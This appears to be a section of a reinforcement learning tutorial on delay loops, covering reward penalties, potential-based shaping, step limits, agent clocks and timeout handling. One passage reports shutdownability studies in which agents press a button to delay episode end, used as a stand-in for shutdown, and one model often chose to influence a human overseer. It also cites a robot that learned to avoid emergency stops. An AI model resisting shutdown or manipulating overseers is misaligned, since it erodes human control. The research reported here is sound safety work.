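The bonus does not fade if the outcome is random. Suppose the agent is searching a maze and finds a television with a remote control that selects channels at random. The agent can't predict the next channel however long it watches, so each press earns another bonus. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze and confirmed that an agent can earn bonuses this way without making progress.

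Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the behaviour to procrastination and reported an unplanned case. Their agent had to find a valuable item in a maze and happened to carry a laser-like gadget that was useless for the task. When it received a bonus for prediction error, it kept firing at the walls instead of exploring. The marks this left were not random, but they were too hard for the agent to predict, so it kept earning the bonus.

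*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) proposed to remedy this by comparing each observation with a memory of the current episode. The agent earns a large bonus only for an observation that would take more than a few steps to reach from anything in memory. Once the channels are all in memory, switching between them earns little. In mazes with very rare rewards, this agent reached the goal at least twice as often as the one with a bonus for prediction error.

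Their formula for the bonus is α(β − C), where C measures how familiar the observation is, from 0 to 1, and α sets the scale. The constant β determines the sign of the bonus, and Savinov and colleagues note that it can therefore make episodes shorter or longer. At β = 1 the bonus is never negative. At β = 0.5 the bonus for a fully familiar observation is −0.5α, which discourages loops but also gives the agent a reason to end the episode if it can. They found that 0.5 worked well when every episode had the same length, and preferred 1 when the length could vary.

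Burda and colleagues avoided this choice by hiding the ends of episodes from the learning algorithm. They observed that in some Atari games, such as Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score, while negative rewards make the agent end the game quickly. They treated losing a game as an ordinary step that returned the agent to the start. The agents still learned to avoid losing, because the start was familiar and they earned little bonus there.

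Random outcomes remained a problem for curiosity bonuses. One approach limits the predictions to features that the agent's actions can affect. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this doesn't help when the agent holds the TV's remote control, because its own action causes the unpredictable change. The same problem arises in a delay loop if switching produces something new to look at. The one-step test should therefore use the bonus that remains late in training as well as the initial bonus.

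### A penalty for each step

The simplest fix is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every step that does not settle the decision. The agent no longer gains by waiting once the remaining per-step reward, c, falls below (1 − γ)R. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.02 per step, a penalty of just over 0.01 is enough.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward, including the one for deciding, also works. In a task that never ends, this shift changes every return equally, so the best policy stays the same. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the best policy can change in tasks with terminal states, because an agent that ends the episode early doesn't receive the later shifts. If the designer subtracts 0.03 from both rewards in this example, committing returns 0.97 and switching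 forever returns −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. Adding a constant to make rewards easier to learn from can therefore create or remove a delay loop by accident.

A penalty that is too large makes the agent decide too early. Suppose that a careful decision takes n more steps than a hasty one and earns D more on average. Without discounting, the agent does better to be careful only if

**penalty per step < D/n**

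In the earlier example, looking once at the options raised the chance of being right from 50% to 80%, so n is 1 and D is 0.3. The penalty was 0.05, so looking first was worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.4, looking first returns 0.4 and guessing immediately returns 0.5, so the agent does better to guess.

The upper limit on the step penalty is lower in long tasks. Suppose that the agent needs 30 steps to earn 1, but can end the episode at once for 0. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, completing the task earns it a total of 0.4. With a penalty of 0.1, the total is −2, so it should give up immediately. If the agent couldn't end the episode early, the larger penalty would do no harm.

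Jena and colleagues trained some agents with only a fixed negative reward at each step, without demonstrations or a reward for success. These agents solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. On GoToDoor they succeeded in 38% of episodes, not far above the 25% expected from choosing one of the four doors at random. RedBlueDoors requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. The agents never completed this task. A step penalty gives the agent a reason to finish, but the difference in reward between good and bad endings has to come from R.

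### A penalty for each switch

The designer can instead penalise only the action that keeps the loop going. *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2018) does this for agents that choose among learned skills, each of which is a small policy that can run for many steps. Without a penalty, the agents learned to drop their current skill after every step. The paper adds a penalty η, called the "deliberation cost", for each change of skill, so the agent benefits from changing only if another skill is better than the current one by more than η.

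They tried several values on four Atari games and averaged the scores over five runs. These are the results when the agent takes only the immediate cost of a switch into account:

| Cost per switch, η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 503 | 7,543 | 366 | 12,254 |
| 0.01 | 830 | 6,170 | 399 | 25,310 |
| 0.02 | 799 | 7,799 | 390 | 22,692 |
| 0.03 | 808 | 4,986 | 382 | 20,766 |

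Some penalty helped in every game, but in Asterix the largest one reduced the score by a third. Harb and colleagues explain that the penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the value of the states, so games with many high rewards need a larger one. The scores are evidence about needless switching in general, because these agents were not putting off a final decision.

In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained agents to steer two simulated aircraft along their routes. At each of 300 steps, the agent could turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Without a penalty, it issued an average of 113.0 instructions per episode and often alternated between left and right turns.

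The researchers then added a penalty that is largest just after an instruction and shrinks to zero over ten steps. The average fell by 87%, to 14.5 instructions. This reduction cannot all be attributed to the penalty, because this version also added a bonus for issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. A program that combined runs of identical turns into single instructions lowered the average further, to 7.2, without changing what the agent had learned.

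The shape of the penalty also changed the timing. If n is the number of steps since the last instruction, the penalty at each step is 1 − n/10 until n reaches 10. Starting from n = 0, the penalties for an isolated instruction add up to 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1 = 5.5, before the researchers' weighting. A second instruction on the very next step adds only 1. The total is therefore 11.5 for seven instructions on consecutive steps, but 38.5 for seven instructions spaced ten or more steps apart. The agent learned to issue its instructions in bursts, which suited Carvell and colleagues because the program could then combine them. In a task where the agent is meant to decide, the same penalty would discourage occasional switches more than rapid bursts of them.

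A switch penalty has a loophole if the agent can also do nothing. In the switch-or-commit example, every step without a commitment is a switch, so penalising switches is the same as penalising steps. But if the designer adds a third action, "wait", that earns 0, the agent can avoid the penalty by holding one option until the step limit. When R is negative, waiting is better than committing, so the penalty stops the visible switching but the agent still doesn't commit.

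If the penalty for switching is too large, the agent will commit to the option it already holds even when another is better. Suppose that committing to A earns 0.8 and committing to B earns 1, with γ = 0.99. An agent that holds A can commit immediately for 0.8, or switch to B and commit on the next step for a discounted return of 0.99 minus the penalty. If the penalty is above 0.19, the agent gets a higher return by committing to A.

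### Potential-based shaping

Penalties offset a bonus that rewards delay. Potential-based shaping changes the bonus itself, so that an agent no longer gains any bonus by going round a loop. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the problem that led to this method. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles to keep collecting the extra reward. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to give such guidance without changing which policies are best.

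The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus

**F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

The agent gains reward when it reaches a better state and loses it when it leaves. For example, the potential for Murphy's soccer agent could be 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. The agent then receives γ when it touches the ball and −1 when it lets go. The −1 comes one step later, so its discounted value is −γ, and the two rewards add up to 0.

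The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. The discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

**γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)**

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose its starting state. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero as T grows. If the episode terminates, the designer makes that term zero by giving every terminal state a potential of 0. Shaping then subtracts Φ(s₀) from every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

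This argument fails when there is a step limit, because a truncated episode can stop in an ordinary state with any potential, and the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) then stays in the return. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that this last state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original one.

The leftover term can make a delay loop more rewarding than deciding. In an example with R = 1, c = 0, γ = 0.99 and T = 50, the potential is 2 while the agent holds either option and 0 once it has committed. An agent that never commits is left with 0.99⁵⁰ × 2 ≈ 1.21 at the end, which is more than the reward of 1 for deciding.

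| Course of action | No shaping | Shaping, last potential kept | Shaping, last potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Never commit | 0 | −0.79 | −2 |

In this example, looping has a higher return than committing whenever γ^T times the potential is greater than R. Raising the step limit to 100 would shrink the leftover to 0.73 and make committing the better choice again. Without discounting, the leftover would be 2 at any step limit.

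A negative potential has the reverse effect and can make the agent commit too early. Suppose that R = −1 and the potential of both options is −2. Without shaping, the agent does better by never committing, which returns 0 rather than −1. With shaping, committing at once returns 1, while never committing returns only 0.79 because the leftover acts as an unplanned timeout penalty.

The usual fix is to set the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, including truncated ones. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does this for curiosity bonuses. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, all truncated episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. Its method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end, even though this may change the best policy.

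Setting the last potential to zero is needed only if the learning algorithm treats the cut-off of a truncated episode as the end of all reward. Some algorithms instead bootstrap at the cut-off, adding the estimated value of the last state as though the task continued. Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential, so an accurate estimate already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term. Setting the last potential to zero as well would then introduce an error of the opposite sign.

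Even when the total rewards are right, the reward for the last step can mislead an agent. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a grid, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 250 steps. To speed up learning, they shifted the potentials of all non-terminal states by a constant (−20 in one setting). When the step limit ended an episode, the potential jumped to zero, so the agent received a large positive shaping reward. Some agents then kept moving back and forth into the square where an earlier episode had been cut off. Agents trained with this shift either found the goal very quickly or did not find it in the available training time. Müller and Kudenko saw no such failure in their tests with neural networks on CartPole and Mountain Car.

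Shaping cannot fix a task whose own rewards favour delay, because it keeps policies in the same order. If a loop earns more than deciding before shaping, it will still earn more afterwards. Müller and Kudenko also note that the incentive to reach the goal has to come from the original reward. The designer should use shaping to replace a bonus for progress, and correct c or R directly if those values are causing the delay.

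The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not what an agent learns in a limited time. In simple table-based learning, shaping is equivalent to starting with value estimates equal to the potentials, a result that Bahrpeyma describes and Wiewiora proved in 2003. If the potential rises as the agent gets closer to a commitment, the agent will tend to try committing early and may settle on the first option that works reasonably well. With enough exploration it would find the better option, but a short training run can produce an agent that commits too early even when the shaping is correct.

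## Setting the step limit and showing the agent the clock

A step limit caps the reward an agent can collect by looping, so a per-step reward that is harmless under one limit can produce a delay loop under a longer one. Whether the agent delays also depends on whether it is time-aware, which means its input includes the number of steps remaining. Pardo and colleagues observed that the designers of popular benchmarks had largely overlooked this input.

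### What the limit does in the switch-or-commit example

Let R = 1, c = 0.02, K = 0 and γ = 0.99. The per-step reward c is then twice (1 − γ)R, so with no step limit the agent does best by never committing. With a limit of T steps, an agent that never commits gets a discounted return of 2 × (1 − 0.99^T), which rises from 0.02 at T = 1 towards 2 as T grows.

Suppose an agent without a clock has only two policies, committing at once and always switching. Committing at once returns 1 under any step limit T. Always switching returns 0.990 at T = 68 and 1.0003 at T = 69. The agent therefore gets a higher return by committing at once if the limit is 68 or less, and by always switching if it is 69 or more.

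A time-aware agent can do better than either policy. With one step left, committing earns 1 and switching earns 0.02, so it should commit. With two steps left, committing still earns 1, but switching and then committing earns 0.02 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01, so it should switch. The same comparison favours switching at every earlier step. The best plan is therefore to switch T − 1 times and then commit on the last step, for a return of 2 − 0.99^(T−1).

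| Step limit, T | Commit at once | Always switch | Switch, then commit on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.191 | 1.086 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.790 | 1.389 |
| 68 | 1 | 0.990 | 1.490 |
| 69 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.495 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.268 | 1.630 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.987 | 1.993 |

When the agent can see the clock, it always decides, but as late as it can. At T = 500, it makes 499 needless switches before deciding. An experimenter who records only the share of episodes that end in a decision would see 100% and miss the delay, so the results should also include the number of steps before each decision.

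The clock makes no difference to some agents. If R is positive and c is below (1 − γ)R, a time-aware agent should commit at once, just as it would without a limit. If R is negative and both c and K are 0, it should never commit, because committing brings a loss even on the last step.

For other rewards with a positive c and γ below 1, always switching beats committing at once when

**γ^T < 1 − (1 − γ)R/c**

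With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a per-step reward of 0.05 makes looping the better policy once the step limit T reaches 23. With a per-step reward of 0.011, looping becomes better once T reaches 239. At 0.01 or below, looping is never better, however long the limit.

These thresholds apply only to the choice between always switching and committing at once. An agent without a clock can also commit at a random time. At T = 69, committing with a 3% chance on each step returns 1.17 on average, because most episodes include both some rewarded switching and a decision. About 12% of episodes still end without a decision.

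### How a hidden clock misleads the agent

With a step limit, the time left is part of the state. Holding option A with 50 steps left is a different state from holding A with one step left, because different rewards can follow. Pardo and colleagues describe such a task as a stack of T copies of the same environment, in which each action moves the agent to the next copy. An agent without a clock can't tell the copies apart. This problem, called state aliasing, forces the agent to store a single value for states whose values differ.

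In the example with T = 69, always switching is worth 1.0003 at the start of the episode and 0.02 on the last step. Suppose that an agent learns by one-step bootstrapping, treats holding A and holding B as the same state, and counts the cut-off as the end of all reward. On 68 of the 69 steps, its target is 0.02 plus 0.99 times its current estimate. On the last step, the target is only 0.02. If it always switches, its estimate v settles where

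v = 0.02 + 0.99 × (68/69) × v

which gives v = 0.82. That is less than the 1 it would get by committing, so the estimate favours committing even though a whole episode of switching returns slightly more. For this learner, looping looks better only from T = 100. The limit at which a loop becomes the better policy and the limit at which a trained agent starts to loop can therefore differ.

An agent's behaviour also affects how often it reaches the step limit. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode. Each step there seems to the agent to carry a 1/T chance of ending the episode. If the agent always leaves that state at once, the chance seems to be zero. In the switch-or-commit example, an agent that commits at once would never reach the limit either. As an agent's policy changes during training, the environment appears to change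 too, and what the agent learned earlier becomes unreliable.

### Experiments with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues devised several small problems to show what an agent loses without a clock. The simplest, the Last Moment problem, has two states. In state A the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap where every further step costs 1. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, which a time-aware agent can learn. For an agent without a clock, they conclude, the best feasible policy is never to jump. (With only two steps and no discounting, jumping at random half the time would earn 0.25 on average, but from three steps on they are right even about random policies.)

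The best plan in the Last Moment problem is to wait and then act at the end, like the time-aware plan in the switch-or-commit example. The designer wants that behaviour here because acting early reduces the total reward.

One experiment used a gridworld with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives a reward of 0, and the episode ends after three steps. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and updates it by bootstrapping. The time-aware agent had a separate table for each time step. It learned to go to the closest goal if it had enough time and to stay put otherwise.

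The agent without a clock always headed for the closest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. Its estimate for a cell next to the larger goal was correct, at 50 − 1 = 49. For a cell one move further away, two-thirds of its updates bootstrapped from the 49 and one-third did not, because the episode had just ended, which gives an estimate of −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × 49 = 31.3. By the same formula, a cell four moves from the goal would be worth about 12, although the goal cannot be reached from there in three steps.

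An agent can act well in this gridworld without a clock by setting out from the cells that are close enough to a goal and staying put in the others. Hiding the clock caused problems during learning. Pardo and colleagues note that methods that wait for the complete return of each episode avoid the leak, but these methods still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

Sometimes the right amount of waiting depends on the time left. In the Queue of Cars problem, the agent drives behind a slow queue and must advance nine slots to reach an exit and earn a reward of 1. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of advancing the car and no risk of collision. Overtaking has an 80% chance of advancing it and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. An agent that always stays in the queue takes 18 steps on average to reach the exit. An agent that always overtakes is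 faster, but it reaches the exit only (8/9)⁹ ≈ 35% of the time, assuming the remaining 10% of attempts leave the car where it was.

The researchers used PPO, a common algorithm for training neural networks to choose actions. With a clock, the agent learned to adjust how much risk it took to the time and distance remaining. Without one, it learned a fixed mix of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and the mix varied from one training run to the next.

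They also ran PPO on 19 standard control tasks, most of which involve simulated robots, with ten training runs per method. The limit was 1,000 steps in all but one task. The time-aware version received the time remaining as an extra input, scaled between −1 and 1. It learned better and more stably on several tasks. At γ = 0.99, the version without a clock often kept up at first and then levelled off. As it improved, it reached the time limit more often and so encountered more of the conflicting returns. At γ = 1, its performance often collapsed.

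In Hopper, the one-legged robot task, the agent earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for each step it stays upright. At γ = 1, the agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus, which resembles a delay loop. The time-aware agent hopped forward and threw itself ahead just before the limit to gain a little more distance. Hiding the clock can therefore contribute to stalling, although the bonus supplied the reward for it. In the switch-or-commit example, by contrast, the agent loses nothing by looping until the last step, and a clock only moves the decision to that step.

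### When to show the clock

In Hopper, an agent that can see the clock makes a final leap that would cause the robot to fall if the episode continued. A clock therefore suits only tasks in which the time limit is one of the rules. If the limit exists only for training, the remedy is to bootstrap at the cut-off.

When the clock belongs in the input, the number of steps remaining is a safer choice than the number of steps taken. The two give the same information only if T never changes.

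Pardo and colleagues list several reasons why agents without a clock often do well. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it. Something else in the input may reveal the time, such as how far a robot has travelled. The agent may rarely see the same state at different times, or γ may be so low that the confusion matters little. Two of these reasons don't apply in a delay loop, because the agent keeps returning to the same states and regularly reaches the limit. Giving the agent a memory of past observations can help, but including the time in its input is simpler and makes its behaviour easier to interpret.

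Showing an agent the remaining time at every step can help it more than stating the limit once. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested this with language models that had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to complete a dialogue. Some were told only the total at the start, while others also saw the remaining time at every turn and did better. To find out why, the researchers added one condition that repeated the total at every turn and another that told the models to estimate the time themselves. An experimenter can use the same controls to separate the effect of the clock from that of a repeated reminder.

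### Choosing the limit

The limit has to leave enough time to finish the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a project that trained a language model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. In the first version, every attempt ran past the length limit and failed the check as an unfinished answer. Neither the reward nor the algorithm was at fault, but the model had nothing to learn from because every attempt was equally bad. The team then gave the attempts room to finish, and by the third version the reward had climbed to 2.96 out of about 3. A high rate of truncation can therefore mean either that the agent is stalling or that the limit is too short for the task.

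A generous limit also has a drawback, because an agent stuck in a loop uses up the whole episode before it can start again. In a million training steps, such an agent would get 100 episodes at T = 10,000 but 10,000 episodes at T = 100.

The limit also changes the incentive to stall, because each extra step raises the return from looping when c is positive and lowers it when c is negative. Suppose that committing gives a reward of −1, each switch gives −0.1, and neither discounting nor a timeout reward applies. Never committing returns −0.5 at T = 5, which is better than committing, but −2 at T = 20, which is worse. Here, the longer limit gives the agent a reason to commit.

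Mountain Car, a standard exercise, shows how much a step limit can affect reported results. The agent must drive a car out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 for each step. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) traces its history. The original implementations of this version had no early cut-off, and agents took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. In 2016, OpenAI Gym introduced a cut-off of 200 steps, which made the task easier for neural networks.

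Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm with cut-offs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter cut-offs made its average performance look better and its runs look more alike, because they limited how low a run's return could go. Suppose nine agents reach the goal in 150 steps and a tenth never does. With a cut-off of 200, the average return is −155, and the stuck agent looks only slightly slower than the rest. With a cut-off of 10,000, the average is −1,135.

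A cut-off also helps the agent explore by moving it back to the start whenever it gets stuck. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of at least 10,000 steps for Mountain Car. They suggest giving every agent the same total number of steps, not the same number of episodes, so that agents with long episodes don't get extra experience. But restarts don't always help. In the Cliff World task, some of their agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to reach the goal.

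Their advice suits tasks in which each step carries a penalty. If c is positive, a limit of 10,000 steps may create the loop that the experimenter wants to avoid. One solution is to train with a limit just long enough for a slow but competent agent to decide, and then test with a longer one. In the switch-or-commit example, a training limit of 10 steps leaves ample time to decide and is far below the threshold of 69.

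The limit can also change during training. *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this because a task's difficulty may vary over time. But if the limit crosses a threshold such as 69, the best policy for an agent without a clock changes too.

### Stopping when progress stops

A fixed limit stops stalled and slow agents at the same step. Another option is to end the episode when the agent stops making progress. Hashemzadeh, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-Goal Distillation*, did this in ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out simple science experiments. Their agent sometimes repeated the same actions, such as moving back and forth between rooms. They limited episodes to 100 steps and also stopped any episode in which the score had not changed for 50 steps.

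They chose 50 because some tasks need many actions before the score rises. The fixed limit may have been the tighter constraint. In four of the 30 task types, the expert demonstrations averaged more than 100 steps, so even an agent that copied the expert would often have run out of time. The agent's average scores on these four ranged from 16 to 64 out of 100, although it had other weaknesses too. It learned by imitating experts, not from rewards, so this experiment doesn't show whether such a rule would change what a reinforcement learning agent prefers.

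A progress rule can cause problems in reinforcement learning. The number of steps since the last progress becomes part of the agent's situation, so leaving it out of the input creates the same problem as a hidden clock. The agent may also learn to prolong the episode with small, useless gains in score. If it expects a loss from deciding, it may instead avoid making progress so that the episode ends sooner.

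A program can also learn when to stop. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Courage to Stop*, compare the habit of finishing every episode to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Their method, LEAST, is meant to avoid spending training time on poor episodes that the agent already knows well. It works as follows:

- For each step number, it stores the agent's value estimates from recent episodes and takes their median.
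- It stops the episode if the current estimate falls below a threshold based on that median.
- If the agent's prediction error is larger than usual, it lowers the threshold, because the agent may still have something to learn.
- If episodes often stop early, it makes the agent's actions more random, to help it find a different course.

In mazes with long, unproductive branches, an ordinary agent's score stuck at around 60 out of 100 as the mazes grew, while the score of the agent with LEAST hardly fell. LEAST also helped three algorithms learn faster and reach higher final scores on simulated robot tasks. But scores sometimes varied more between runs, and an agent could return to the same bad course after a restart because its policy had not changed. The method also needed enough past episodes for comparison. On a task with a four-legged robot, the average score was 4,718 when LEAST started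 with 50 stored episodes and 6,836 when it started with 250.

LEAST addresses only one part of the delay-loop problem, wasted training time. It stops episodes with low estimated value, but a loop that yields high reward has a high estimated value. If nearly every recent episode was the same loop, the median would also reflect that loop, and the current episode would look normal. A fixed limit or a count of repeated states would still catch the loop.

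### Agents that can move the limit

All of these methods assume that the agent can't change the limit. In the switch-or-commit example with T = 60, always switching returns 0.91 and committing at once returns 1. Suppose the agent can also press a button that extends the episode by 20 steps, and that pressing it takes one step and earns the usual 0.02. Pressing the button once and then always switching returns 1.10, so the agent now does better by looping than by committing at once.

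Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents in gridworlds with such a button. They were concerned that advanced AI systems might resist being shut down, and used the end of an episode to represent shutdown. In their main example, the episode ends after four steps, or after eight if the agent enters the cell with the button. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short episode, but needs a long one to reach a coin worth 3. Its input includes its position and whether the coins and the button are still there, but not a clock.

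Agents with an ordinary reward, equal to the value of each coin, learned to press the button almost every time. This was the best policy because, at the discount factor of 0.95, a coin worth 3 still counts for 2.1 if it comes seven steps after the coin worth 2, and seven steps is the longest possible gap in an eight-step episode. The agents pressed the button to gain time for something useful, so this was not a delay loop, but the same incentive would lead an agent in a delay loop to press it too.

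The researchers' alternative is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. It groups episodes in the same gridworld, 64 at a time in this experiment, and reduces the reward for episode lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In the i-th episode of a group, a coin of value v earns

**λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × v/m**

Here N is the number of earlier episodes in the group that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the largest discounted coin total available at that length. The constant λ was 0.9. Suppose there are two possible lengths and the first four episodes were all long. The multiplier for the fifth episode is 0.9² = 0.81 if it is also long and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it is short.

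The agent would gain by choosing the length it has chosen less often, but it can't remember the earlier episodes or tell which one it is in. Its best policy is therefore to choose among the lengths at random with equal probability, and to collect as much as possible within the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues proved this for groups of more than one episode.

They used a score called neutrality to measure how evenly an agent chose between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. A second score, usefulness, is the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks in gridworlds that the networks had not seen in training. They trained the networks with PPO and a related algorithm,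 A2C, and also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based, one gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model, new prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

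The PPO and A2C agents could see the time left until shutdown, but those trained with the ordinary reward still chose the same episode length every time in a given gridworld. Seeing the clock therefore did not make them indifferent to episode length. In 1,000 test prompts, the language model trained with the ordinary reward always pressed the button, while the one trained with DReST pressed it 436 times. Both models always took the best coin for the length they had chosen.

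Cullen and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts in which the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The model with the ordinary reward chose to do so 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47% of the time.

The formula requires an estimate of m, the most that the agent could collect at each length. Thornley and colleagues tested how accurate this estimate must be by leaving m out of the formula and making one coin worth more than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But a score of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89% to 11%, so the agent could still strongly favour one length. The tests were also limited to small gridworlds and multiple-choice prompts, and the language model took much longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

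DReST has a more basic drawback for a designer who wants prompt decisions, because it makes the agent neutral about delay rather than opposed to it. In the switch-or-commit example with c = 0 and T = 10, an agent that followed the DReST ideal would commit equally often at each of the ten steps. It would always decide, but after 4.5 switches on average. It would also need a clock to spread its decisions evenly, because its chance of committing would have to rise from 1/10 on the first step to 1/9 on the second, and so on up to 1 on the last.

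## Choosing the reward for a timed-out episode

When the step limit cuts an episode off, the learning program still has to put a value on whatever would have come next. It can count the future as worth nothing, add a penalty, or estimate what the agent would have earned if the episode had continued. This choice alone can determine whether an agent does better to loop or to commit. (Some developers of language models drop timed-out attempts from training instead, which a later section discusses.)

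### The learning target under each treatment

On an ordinary step, an agent that learns by one-step bootstrapping uses the target r + γ·v(s′), where r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. When the agent commits, the target is simply R, because nothing follows. The treatments differ only on the last step of a truncated episode:

| Treatment | Target on the last step | In the switch-or-commit example |
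|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the cut-off | r | c |
| Penalty | r + K, with K below 0 | c + K |
| Bootstrapping | r + γ·v(s′) | c + γ·v(s′) |

Pardo and colleagues call bootstrapping at the cut-off "partial-episode bootstrapping", because it treats the truncated episode as the start of a longer one. A method that uses whole returns can do the same by adding γ^T·v(s_T) to the episode's sum of discounted rewards, where s_T is the state at the cut-off.

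An experimenter who leaves K at 0 may be using either the first treatment or bootstrapping. The only way to be sure is to check the code, because the algorithm determines whether anything is counted after the last reward. A program that reads only a single `done` signal will treat every cut-off as a true termination. But *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits but not at true terminations as standard practice for off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience that earlier policies produced.

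### How the treatment can reverse the decision

Let R = 1, c = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, as in the earlier examples. Committing at once returns 1 regardless of how the timeout is treated. The table shows the value of always switching.

| Treatment | T = 50 | T = 100 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the cut-off (K = 0) | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.99 |
| Penalty (K = −1) | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| Bootstrapping | 2 | 2 | 2 |

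With bootstrapping, every step has the same target, so the value of always switching satisfies v = 0.02 + 0.99v. The solution is v = 2, which does not depend on T.

An agent without a clock that can only commit at once or switch forever should therefore commit at T = 50 if nothing follows the cut-off, and switch forever if the program bootstraps. At T = 100, committing is better only with the penalty. At T = 500, switching forever is better under all three treatments. The penalty of 1 raises the limit at which switching forever becomes better from 69 steps to 110, but does not remove the incentive to do so at longer limits.

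In this example, the rewards make looping the best policy when there is no step limit, and bootstrapping makes the agent learn as though there were none. A short limit with K = 0 hides the incentive to loop. A designer who sees the agent commit at T = 50 may conclude that the rewards are sound, then find that the agent loops when the limit is raised to 100.

If the signs of c and R change, bootstrapping favours the opposite behaviour. Suppose that R = −1 and c = −0.02. Committing at once then returns −1. With K = 0 and T = 50, never committing returns −0.79, so the agent does better to wait for the cut-off, which ends its losses. With bootstrapping, never committing is worth −2, so committing is better. Bootstrapping favours looping only when c/(1 − γ) is greater than R, which is also the test for a task without a limit.

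Counting the future as worth nothing can also act as a hidden penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a program that fine-tuned a robot's policy while an expert could trigger an emergency stop. When the program counted each stop as a termination, the robot learned to avoid stops even if the fine-tuning reward was always zero. Termination alone was enough to cause this, because an episode that has ended can't yield any more value. The robot lost the behaviour that fine-tuning was supposed to preserve, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to mark each stop as a truncation and bootstrap from the next state.

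### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty for timing out arrives on the last step, so discounting multiplies it by γ^(T−1). Suppose that the reward is R = −1 for deciding and K = −10 for timing out, with no penalty for switching (c = 0). Without discounting, deciding gives the better return. With discounting, never deciding returns −10 × γ^(T−1), which is better than −1 from T = 23 at γ = 0.9, from T = 231 at γ = 0.99 and from T = 2,303 at γ = 0.999.

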